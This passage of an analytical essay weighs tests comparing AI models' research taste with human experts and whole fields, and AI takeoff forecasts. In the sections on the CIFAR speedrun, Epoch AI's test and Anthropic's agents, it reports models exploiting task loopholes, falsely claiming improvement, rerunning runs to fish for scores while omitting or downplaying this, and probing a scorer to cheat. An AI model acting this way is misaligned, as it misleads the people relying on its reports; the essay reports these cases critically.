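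Transcripts of the discussions suggest how they helped. Of 129 disagreements, 17 per cent arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9 per cent because one didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can quickly settle such cases, but is less likely to settle the 23 per cent that came from different expectations about how a technique would turn out, or the 21 per cent in which researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57 per cent agreement, no better than one confident person. The benefit therefore came from exchanging information, unlike the gain from averaging independent forecasts, which needs no contact between the forecasters.

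For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They used that researcher's preference as the label. To estimate human accuracy, they drew a score for each proposal at random from the other discussion pair, and the same proposal came out ahead 77 per cent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

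Both the label and the human score therefore come from people who had already talked to a colleague. The nearest figure for lone researchers is the 59 per cent in the bottom row of the table, about the same as Fable 5's score. That comparison overstates how well the model does against a lone researcher, because the solo figure compares two noisy judgments with each other. A lone researcher would probably match the final labels more than 59 per cent of the time, but less than 77. When a reader raised the main point online, Baig and colleagues agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

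The 17-point gap also depends on a few proposals and one type of pair. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without them, researchers scored about 70 per cent and Fable 5 scored 62. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same research question, Fable 5 scored 31 per cent when it could see the question, and researchers scored 82. It tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although it was told to ignore this. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent with the questions visible, and researchers scored 76.

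One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the models may have had to predict that person's preferences more than the views of safety researchers in general. This seems to have made little difference to Fable 5. On the 79 pairs where the other researchers had a clear majority, it matched the label about 62 per cent of the time and the majority about 60 per cent of the time.

The published scores cover 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026, and show no steady improvement over time. Opus 5, the newest, scored 51 per cent. Haiku 4.5, a much smaller Anthropic model and the oldest in the test, scored 56 per cent. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59 per cent, and 66 per cent when it could also read the researchers' scores and comments on other proposals. With 92 pairs, each score has a standard error of about five points, so most of these differences could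 be due to chance. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out after the team published its results.

### One researcher at a bad moment

Anthropic had another copy of Claude judge its models' next steps against those of individual researchers, at 129 points where the researcher had taken a detour. Mythos Preview scored highest, at 64 per cent. Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, scored 51 per cent.

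Comparing two advisers only at the moments when one of them chose badly is unfair to that adviser, whether or not a panel or field is involved. Suppose two equally good advisers each suggest a good next step 70 per cent of the time, independently of each other. If we look only at the moments when the first chose badly, the second will have a good suggestion at 70 per cent of them and will seem far better. If we looked only at the second adviser's bad moments, the first would seem better by the same margin.

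The result depends heavily on which moments are chosen. When Anthropic tested 127 other points, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent at points where the researcher went astray. If both sets are typical, the judge would prefer the models' suggestions more than half the time only if researchers went astray at more than two-thirds of their decisions. Anthropic doesn't say how common these detours are, but it is hard to believe that its researchers take them most of the time.

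The judge's hindsight also makes the comparison uneven. The judge could see where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so any detours it would have caused remained unknown. The results are more useful for comparing models with one another, since each was tested on the same moments, and Anthropic mainly presents them that way.

### A superhuman threshold without human scores

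TastyBench has no human baseline, but it still draws a conclusion about superhuman taste. It took 38 papers from early 2024 about using reinforcement learning to improve language models, and ranked them by how quickly each gathered citations in its first 15 months. Models compared short descriptions of the papers' ideas two at a time, and TastyBench measured how well the resulting order correlated with the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly.

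To set a threshold for superhuman ability, the developers let Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results. They treated its score of 0.525 as a rough lower bound. They said they were quite confident that leading models did not have superhuman research taste, but were more cautious about calling the models worse than people.

The missing human score undermines the first conclusion as well as the second. The threshold of 0.525 came from a model with extra information, and it may be far above what any expert could reach from the short descriptions. If experts had reached a correlation of 0.1, a model with 0.2 would have outperformed them and still fallen well below the threshold. The models' poor scores show that the task was hard for them, but it may have been just as hard for people.

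### Predicting results in neuroscience

Tests with outcome labels avoid the problem of an answer key written by the field. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced an early one, BrainBench. Each item pairs a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with an altered version that reports a different finding, and the task is to pick the original. Neuroscientists chose in an online study. For each model, the researchers measured how predictable the wording of each version was and counted the more predictable version as the model's answer. The models beat the experts, and a model with extra training on neuroscience papers did better still.

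This was a real win at predicting results, but it is weaker evidence of research taste than the title might suggest. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners, whether or not the patterns resemble human language. Wen and colleagues add that the task is fairly easy, since even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80 per cent. The two versions share the same background and methods, so a judge only has to decide which finding fits, whereas a scientist choosing a project has to compare different studies that have no findings yet.

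### Predicting which AI method will win

Wen and colleagues came closer to that choice by asking which of two AI methods would perform better. Their 25 experts in natural language processing spent an average of nine minutes per judgment, and about two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. On the 45 pairs, the five-person panels were right 48.9 per cent of the time and the AI system 64.4 per cent.

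The paper doesn't give the average score of a single expert, but its other figures allow an estimate. Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75.1 per cent of the time. If they agreed equally often when the majority was right and when it was wrong, the average expert was right about 49 per cent of the time (0.751 × 0.489 + 0.249 × 0.511). That is about the same as the panel's score, so voting would not have made the panel more accurate than its average member.

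The experts' agreement rate of 75.1 per cent, which the team likens to agreement between conference reviewers, is only slightly above chance. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 per cent of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. The experts' failure therefore looks more like a lack of useful information than a shared blind spot. Nine minutes with two summaries may not have been enough to form a real opinion.

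The scoring slightly favoured the humans. The AI system saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it answered correctly both times, while the human procedure had no such check. But the system also had advantages, including its fine-tuning and a tool that searched for related papers.

With only 45 pairs, the system's score has a standard error of about seven points. A larger test using new ideas would have taken a lot of researchers' time. The team also tried the system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, each of which had taken researchers an average of 103 hours to carry out. The system was right on 21, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12. No experts made predictions on these comparisons, so there is no human score to set beside the system's.

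### Newer tests with measured results

*SciPredict* (2026) tested predictions of experimental outcomes in the natural sciences. Leading models predicted 14 to 26 per cent of the outcomes correctly, and experts in the relevant fields about 20 per cent. The experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right on 80 per cent of the questions they considered most predictable and on 5 per cent of those they considered infeasible to predict, while the models showed no comparable ability. For a laboratory deciding which experiments it can skip, this ability may matter more than a few points of average accuracy.

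The pattern was different in the management study, where the editors' confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.056). The fine-tuned models, however, were right 94.6 per cent of the time, averaged over the eight fields, on the tenth of pitches they were most confident about. GPT-5.5, without fine-tuning, was severely overconfident on the same pitches. Training on labelled examples seems to make a model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy, as well as improving its answers. Scientists may similarly have learned how far to trust their predictions about experiments in their own field, because results regularly correct them.

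Jaffe and Sherburn tested whole research efforts instead of single predictions. A person or model designed the experiments for a fixed problem, and a separate AI system coded and ran them. The score is a multiplier on computing time, so a model that needs half as much as the expert scores 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

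This comparison sets the best human attempt on each problem against the model's average over six runs, so it favours the humans, whereas Anthropic's test of detours favoured the model. Even so, Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per run, and it would presumably have beaten a typical expert by more. But the experts couldn't use AI to help design experiments or interpret results, so the test doesn't compare the model with researchers as many of them now work.

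The clear scoring system probably helped the models. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and gave models only a general description of the goal. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems this could be chance. No experts tried the harder version, so their scores might have fallen as much. The strongest experts had one clear advantage. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another strong Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

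Other studies compare models with one another and show them getting better at prediction. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small fine-tuned models matched or beat leading general ones at judging which idea would do better on public leaderboards. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models choose which change to an AI training process to try, and measured regret, or how far the chosen change fell short of the best one available. Giving a model the records of three other projects cut its regret in a fourth by 78 per cent.

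Across 13 models, adding knowledge of this kind could improve the ranking of changes more than switching models did. A fair human comparison would therefore need experts who had studied the same records. It would also need results that nobody could look up. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) describes a growing collection of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine whose outcomes stay hidden until a model has given its final prediction.

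### The scores side by side

The table gives the human baselines and the best AI scores. The percentages cannot be compared across studies because guessing yields 25 per cent in the management test and 50 per cent in the tests of AI safety proposals and AI methods.

| Test | Label | Human baseline | Human score | AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management pitches, Gong and colleagues | Verdict: journal tier | Average expert | 36.2% | 59.2% |
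| | | Majority of about 3 experts | 41.6% | 59.2% |
| | | Average junior researcher | 31.7% | 59.2% |
| | | Majority of about 21 juniors | 40.8% | 59.2% |
| Safety proposals, Baig and colleagues | Verdict: one researcher's preference after discussion | Researchers who had also discussed the proposals | 77% | 60% |
| Next steps, Anthropic | Verdict: Claude's judgment with hindsight | One researcher, at poor moments | – | Preferred 64% of the time |
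| | | One researcher, at strong moments | – | Preferred about 20% of the time |
| TastyBench | Verdict: speed of citation | None | – | Poor |
| BrainBench | Outcome: published finding | Neuroscience experts | Below the models | Above the experts |
| AI methods, Wen and colleagues | Outcome: winning method | Majority of 5 experts | 48.9% | 64.4% |
| | | Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 60.0% | 64.4% |
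| Natural sciences, *SciPredict* | Outcome: experimental result | Experts in the field | About 20% | 14–26% |
| Designing experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn | Outcome: computing time to reach a score | Best of at least 2 experts | 1 | 2.3 |

Changing the human baseline changes the size of the AI lead and sometimes which side is ahead. In management, the model leads the average expert by 23 points and the experts' majority by about 18. On the safety proposals, Fable 5 might be close to a researcher working alone, but it is well behind researchers who have discussed the proposals with each other.

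Practice on the task matters at least as much. The systems that beat voting panels had trained on thousands of examples with the same kind of label as the test. General-purpose models without that training did worse than the average editor at naming journal tiers, and no better than chance at predicting which AI method would win. Neither study reports giving its experts practice with feedback. If editors had first seen the correct tiers for a hundred pitches, they might have learned what separates the tiers, and the gap between them and the model would then reflect differences in judgment more and familiarity with the test less.

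## Has AI been tested against the best a whole field has done?

The experts in these tests spent minutes, hours or days on a task, alone or with a few colleagues. A field may spend decades on one problem, and afterwards people remember the best result. That result is hard to beat even if nobody in the field has special taste, because it is the best of many attempts.

### The best of many attempts

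Suppose that n equally able groups work on the same problem independently, and that the quality of their results follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The probability density of the best result at a quality of x is:

nφ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹

Here φ(x) is the density of a single result at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a single result falls below x. Any of the n groups could have the best result, x, and the other n − 1 results must all fall below it. Averaging x over the density of the best result gives its expected value.

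| Independent attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Only about 6 per cent of single attempts would match the expected best of ten, and about 0.6 per cent the expected best of 100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited an average of three experts per problem. If the experts' results followed this curve, the best of the three would be about 0.8 standard deviations above a typical expert, well short of the best result from a field of 100 groups.

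Suppose a newcomer is exactly as able as those hundred groups and makes one attempt. The newcomer has about a 1 per cent chance of beating their record, because all 101 attempts are equally likely to be the best. With 100 attempts the chance is 50 per cent, and with 900 it is 90 per cent. In general, m attempts beat the best of n with probability m/(m + n). An AI system could therefore beat a field's best result just by trying more often, so anyone who credits it with better taste needs to know how many attempts each side made.

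Real groups' results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, the expected best of 100 falls to about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, the same as for about 35 independent attempts. But scientists also build on one another's results, as Henrich's toolmakers do, so a method improved a dozen times may be far better than any first attempt.

### How far Go players had fallen short

Go is the clearest case of an AI system surpassing a whole human tradition. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned from human games and from games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. In May 2017 a stronger version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, three games to none. It also beat a team of five world champions who consulted one another on every move.

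The five champions played as a panel, but one game played in a light-hearted mood is little evidence of how much they gained from conferring. The spectators' reactions may be more informative. During the game Ke Jie pointed out a possible move for AlphaGo, and other professionals teased him about it until AlphaGo played it. Most people in that room would probably have voted against the move.

AlphaGo had learned from human games, so its wins over people left open how much of its strength came from those games. DeepMind answered this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than the versions that had studied human games.

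A field's best single result can also make the field look better than it is. In 2018 a Chinese Go program called Golaxy played 41 top professionals and beat 40 of them, losing only to Xie Ke, even though it gave up the usual compensation for moving second. If every player had a 1 in 41 chance of winning, at least one of them would win about 64 per cent of the time. Looking only at the best human result would show a win, even though each player was very likely to lose.

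Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, give a measure of how far the tradition had fallen short. They examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used KataGo, another superhuman program, to simulate 10,000 game patterns. They then compared the player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the program's preferred move. A smaller difference gave the move a higher score.

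The quality of professional Go play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Professionals had played for decades with a clear winner and loser in almost every game, but they had not found the better moves from this feedback.

The results for new moves suggest why. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that made the sequence of play different from every earlier game in their data. Before the superhuman programs, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards they scored 0.09 points lower. Professionals before 2016 therefore had good reason to keep to familiar openings, since the new moves people tried were usually worse, although better moves existed that hardly anybody was finding.

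Players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

The flat trend before 2016 may hide some progress. Shin and colleagues adjusted for differences between players, so their estimates could miss improvement that came from stronger generations replacing weaker ones. KataGo's scores may also favour players who had learned the style of similar programs. Still, the rise after 2016 is abrupt, and it probably understates how far the tradition fell short, because professionals still don't play as well as the programs.

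Go has a fixed goal and a quick, certain result, and most research has neither. Each game AlphaGo Zero played against itself took little computing time and ended in a win or loss it could learn from. A scientist has to decide what is worth finding out, may wait years for an answer, and may then disagree with colleagues about what it means. The history of Go is good evidence that experts with plenty of feedback can overlook better options for generations, but it is weaker evidence that a machine could find what a science has overlooked, because the machine would have no comparable way to check its guesses.

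### Open problems as a test

Mathematics is more like Go than most research is. Once somebody has stated a problem, the goal is fixed, and other people or a computer can check a proposed proof. An AI that solves an old problem has also done better than everyone who tried and failed.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of 100 points spaced one unit apart has 99 such pairs, and a 10-by-10 square grid has 180. He showed that, for large numbers of points, a grid with carefully chosen spacing does somewhat better, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this grid. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. The technology news site The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

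On this problem, the model did what no mathematician had done in 80 years. A judge trained on verdict labels might well have advised against the attempt, because anyone who trusted Erdős's conjecture would have expected a search for a counterexample to fail.

Such a success is more impressive if many people had made a serious attempt, but their number is seldom known because mathematicians rarely publish their failures. Thousands of people may have spent an evening on a famous problem, and only a few may have spent a year on it. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much the number of attempts matters. If n similar attempts have all failed and nothing else is known about the chance of success, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(n + 2). That is about 8 per cent after 10 failures and 0.1 per cent after 1,000. Success after 1,000 failures is therefore much stronger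 evidence that the solver is better than its predecessors than success after 10.

The number of attempts matters for AI too. If a company gives a model 500 open problems and announces the one it solves, that success is also the best of many attempts.

Solving a problem takes some taste, because most approaches to a hard problem lead nowhere, but it is different from choosing the problem. OpenAI's model didn't have to notice that distances between points were an interesting subject, because Erdős had already asked the question and generations of mathematicians had treated it as worth answering. Hall and Myers found the same division in political science, where models were better at designing studies than at picking questions. Testing a model against the best question a field has ever asked would be hard, since people may need decades to recognise which question that was.

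### Public records

Some contests in AI research publish each new record, which makes it easier to see what people have already tried. In the nanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* treats the contest as a public record of cumulative human effort. One of the deeper human contributions was Muon, a training method developed through original research for the contest in October 2024, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI systems are credited with helping on four recent improvements.

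*An apple picking model for AI R&D* also describes a case in which an AI method beat the best human entries. The task was to speed up code used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The AI's version was more than 15 per cent better than the best human one. The expert engineers who had set the task accepted the result as legitimate, but said the AI had used a similar strategy to the best human entries and executed it better. The AI therefore beat a field's best work, but this took more skill in carrying out an idea than in choosing one.

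A record is also easier to beat when few people have worked on it. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on training an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached the state of the art but also exploited loopholes in the task. The testers chose this contest partly because people had put some effort into it but had not pursued it very aggressively.

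In Vals AI's *RSI Index*, models get 24 hours to run experiments on one chip and find a way to compress a body of text. The reference is a human-made program that needs 1.2435 bits per byte of text, including the size of the program that decompresses it. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 1.2505, less than 1 per cent worse, at a cost of $443. The next best model, Opus 5.5, was about 5.5 per cent worse. The models had no internet access, but they may well have read about earlier compression methods during training, so a score close to the reference doesn't show that they came up with the ideas themselves.

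Prime Intellect, an AI company, looked more directly for new ideas. It ran newer models, including Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as autonomous researchers. It gave them no internet access because agents in earlier experiments seemed to rely too much on other people's entries. The models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked all resembled methods in the literature.

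Some of the most dramatic figures come from comparisons with much weaker baselines. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model made a small training program about 52 times faster, and that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. One researcher's work is a useful baseline, but it provides little evidence of what many engineers could achieve if they competed on the same program for a year.

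### Reinventing a published method

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which reports a test of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The group asked the models to invent a technique for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a language model after its initial training on text. The human standard was a recent advance, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on a chip, 75 times as much as Jaffe and Sherburn allow for one run.

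On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement over a strong starting method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it had.

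These low scores don't show that the models are worse than a typical researcher, because Epoch AI took its target from the field's successes. Researchers try many post-training ideas, and those that fail rarely become papers. Suppose 100 teams each tried one idea, the average improvement was zero, and the results followed a bell curve. The best idea's expected gain would be about 2.5 standard deviations. An idea with 15 per cent of that gain would be about 0.4 standard deviations above the average and would beat roughly 65 of the 100. Nobody knows the real number of teams or spread of results, but the example shows that a model can fall far short of a field's best result and still do better than most of its researchers.

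SDPO's developers also chose their own problem and the tests they used to present their method, while the models had to work on a task built around SDPO's success. A result picked for being successful is more likely to have benefited from luck, so SDPO's advantage might shrink if somebody repeated the work.

This does not fully excuse the models. Both reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation between them, although their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best score from ten runs of a useless method will on average be 1.5 standard deviations too high, for the same reason that the best of ten research groups does so well. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. A laboratory that acted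 on either write-up would have wasted time on a method that did little.

The test measured the ability to make an idea work as well as to think of one. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently seen the SDPO paper during training, and Epoch AI separately gave Fable 5 the full text. None of them matched the original result, so some of the gap comes from difficulty in making a known idea work. A human team would have been a useful comparison, because people often struggle to reproduce papers too.

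R&D World reports on another experiment, in which two AI agents each received the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The original researchers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One reviewer, David Africa, called the choice of experiments and methods "bizarre". The original submissions were not chosen for being a field's best work, so selection can't explain this failure in the same way. But the experiment covered only two papers, and its results were reviewers' judgments. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them hard to please.

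### Nine agents and two researchers

Anthropic's best-known comparison gave a very different result. Its agents recovered 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong AI model with only a weaker model to teach it. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

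Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a small model label which of two chatbot replies was better, then trained a larger model using only those unreliable labels. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

Gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the score the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60 per cent and the ceiling was 80, a student that scored 70 would have recovered half the gap.

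The two sides had very different resources and tasks. The table assumes that the researchers worked eight hours a day.

| | Researchers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 9 |
| Time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Total working hours | About 112 | 800 |
| Task | Tune four published methods | Propose and test any method |
| Starting point | Earlier papers | The researchers' code and results |
| Gap recovered | 23% | 97% |

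The agents worked about seven times as many hours as the two researchers. They cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour for each agent, which is probably less than a specialist's pay. Wen, Qiu and colleagues don't give a comparable figure for the researchers' computing time, so readers can't tell which side got more from each experiment.

The extra hours alone probably don't explain the result. A training run took less than two hours, so 800 hours allow at least 400 runs and 112 hours allow at least 56. If the attempts were independent, the expected best of 400 would be only about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the best of 56. But the agents shared findings and code, so each could start from the best result so far, and over hundreds of runs these improvements can add up to a much larger gain than luck would produce.

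The agents also began where the people had stopped. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes the agents' work as "five further days" and plots their progress from the human result. A fairer test would have given the two researchers another five days and let them try new methods too. The 23 per cent figure measures how well two people could tune four existing methods in a week, not the best they could have invented, let alone the best the whole field could have done.

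People also supplied some of the variety in the agents' research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different broad direction to explore. When they ran nine agents without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own labels, and their results were worse. In Kitcher's terms, people had to impose the division of cognitive labour. The directions were vague, though, and the agents worked out the methods and experiments themselves. Several agents succeeded in directions that the human researchers had expected to fail.

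The scoring favoured the agents too. They could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. For example, an agent could change its answer to one question, leave the others alone, and see whether its score went up. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. The 97 per cent may therefore be somewhat inflated.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding problems. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the leading methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The agents had made a real improvement, but at least some of it depended on the models and data the agents had used.

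Even with these limits, the agents clearly beat two competent researchers on a problem that people had chosen and made easy to score. It is less clear that they won through research taste. Wen, Qiu and colleagues ask whether this kind of work needs taste or just diversity. When they had Claude write a large collection of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded well founded did not work. The agents did best when they could test an idea quickly and drop it. That approach suits experiments that take two hours. If each experiment took a month and most of a laboratory's computers, the agents could test far fewer ideas, and their ability to judge an idea beforehand would matter much more.

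## Which baseline should a claim of superhuman research taste use?

Anthropic's agents beat two researchers, but that alone doesn't make the agents superhuman, because a better colleague or a larger team might also have beaten those two people. Anyone who predicts when AI will surpass humans at research has to specify which humans they mean. One detailed forecast uses the top researcher at an AI company. Critics of individual baselines argue that communities do science, so a machine could surpass every individual scientist and still fall well short of the scientific community as a whole.

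### How far above the top researcher?

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, models mathematically how AI could speed up its own development. It defines two milestones by comparison with people. A superhuman AI researcher has the research taste of the top human researcher and can do all of an AI company's research without human researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the top human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher.

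These definitions need a scale. The authors measure taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment, and give the median researcher a score of 1. The score then rises by a constant factor with each standard deviation. Someone at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, scores 3.7. A researcher z standard deviations above the median therefore has this score:

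Taste = 3.7^(z/3)

Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.55, so the top researcher, at z = 3, scores about 3.7 times the median. The superintelligent researcher is ahead by six more standard deviations, twice the top researcher's lead over the median. That puts it at z = 9, with a score of 3.7³, or about 51 times the median. If the leads were measured in scores instead of standard deviations, the top researcher would lead the median by 2.7, and a further lead of 5.4 would give the superintelligent researcher a score of only 9.1.

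Nobody can check the upper part of this scale against real people. On a normal curve, about one person in nine billion billion is at least nine standard deviations above the median, so finding one would take a population roughly a billion times the world's present size. A reader who had discussed the model with its authors said they had "no idea" whether such a person would find research ideas 50 times better.

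The authors replied that their full model includes limits on taste, so growth eventually slows, and that the simple formula is a good approximation around the human range. They cited a survey of 12 people whose answers implied that taste grows by about the same factor per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. They advised taking this result with "a huge grain of salt", and it covers only the first three of the nine standard deviations.

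The upper milestone is also very sensitive to estimates of how much people differ. In a 2026 update, AI Futures, the group behind the model, reported that one author had raised the top researcher's score from 3.7 to 4, while another estimated 4.35. The superintelligent researcher's score is the cube of this number, so it rises from about 51 to 64 or 82. Increasing the top researcher's score by 18 per cent, from 3.7 to 4.35, raises the milestone by more than 60 per cent.

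Even a median baseline needs a defined group. For a broader milestone covering nearly all intellectual work, the baseline is the median performance of everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, if they had all trained for the job. If the baseline were instead the median member of each profession, a small, highly selective profession would set a different standard from a large one.

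### A company full of top researchers

The detailed definition of a superhuman AI researcher uses a group of people as the baseline. The system must give a present-day AI company as much taste as the company would have if all its human researchers were as skilled as the best one. In the model, a company's taste is the average of its researchers' scores. On the scale above, that average is about 1.1, because a few high scorers pull it slightly above the median. Raising everyone to 3.7 would multiply the company's taste by about 3.4.

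The same reader objected that averaging probably understates the contribution of people who set research directions. Suppose three researchers in a company of 1,000 score 3.7. They supply only about 1 per cent of the total, but they may decide what the other 997 work on. If they already made every important decision, the company would operate at close to 3.7, and an AI that matched them would add almost nothing.

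The authors accepted the point. They had planned to replace the average but had not got to it. They thought a more faithful version would be complicated because it would have to track how much computing power each person or AI controls. They added that the model also leaves out any benefit from combining human and AI taste. Real companies presumably fall between the two extremes, so the same AI could multiply a company's taste by anything from 1 to 3.4, depending on who makes the decisions.

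Using test results in the model raises a similar uncertainty. Jaffe and Sherburn did this with their measurements of how efficiently AI systems design experiments. If the recent trend continued and their test problems were representative of AI research, the probability that better taste alone would produce ever-faster progress would rise from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028.

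But their human baseline is the best of about three experts per problem, who would on average be 0.8 standard deviations above a typical expert. If their typical expert is as good as the median researcher at an AI company, that baseline scores 1.4, and Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 gives it a score of about 3.3, just short of the top researcher's 3.7. If their best experts are already as good as the company's top researcher, Opus 5.5 scores 8.5 and is far beyond the milestone. We can't tell from the test which case holds. The test also covers only fixed problems, while a superhuman AI researcher would have to choose the problems too.

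### Is there much room above the best people?

In *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, Kokotajlo argues that the best human is far below the limit of research taste. The argument starts from a guess that the best researchers have ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, despite very similar brains, genes and experience. If such small differences have such a large effect, larger differences should have a larger effect. In a human population trillions of times larger, Kokotajlo expects some people with fairly ordinary brains to have at least ten times the taste of today's best scientists. AI systems can also differ from human brains in size or experience by a factor of a thousand. Evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, so it would be surprising if the limit were just above the best human.

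Greenblatt agreed that, given this argument, improvements to AI are more valuable than they would otherwise seem, and roughly estimated the effect. If AI algorithms improve by some factor, the research labour they can supply might grow by that factor to the power of 1.3, instead of in direct proportion. A tenfold improvement would then yield about 20 times as much labour. Greenblatt had no strong view on how much of this would come from taste.

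The argument depends heavily on the guess of a tenfold difference, and the AI Futures Model implies a smaller one. On its scale, someone at the 90th percentile scores about 1.75 and the top researcher scores 3.7, which is only 2.1 times as high. On the same scale, a population a trillion times larger than today's would contain a researcher only about four times better than the best of the eight billion people alive now. Part of the discrepancy may come from comparing different groups, since the best scientist in a whole field is probably better than the best at one company.

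Small advantages in several skills can also combine into a large overall advantage, even if the room for further improvement is limited. Suppose good research requires eight skills whose effects multiply. Someone 18 per cent better than the median at each would be about 3.7 times as good overall. But some skills have a ceiling. A person who interprets 85 per cent of results correctly can improve by only about 18 per cent before there are no mistakes left to remove. The ceiling may be much higher for choosing among millions of possible experiments, so Kokotajlo could still be right about taste as a whole.

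If Kokotajlo is right, passing the best human would be an early milestone, and much larger gains would follow. The argument doesn't show how the best human compares with a whole field.

### The case for a larger unit

The AI researcher François Chollet argued for a larger unit than one person in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. In his view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and one brain can do little without them. No single person could build an advanced AI system, though a civilisation can. A machine somewhat more intelligent than a person would therefore be one more contributor to a very large effort, and could not redesign itself alone.

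Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that surpassing one human mind is different from surpassing what people achieve together. An average person today can do far more than a genius could in the Stone Age, because people share and accumulate discoveries over time.

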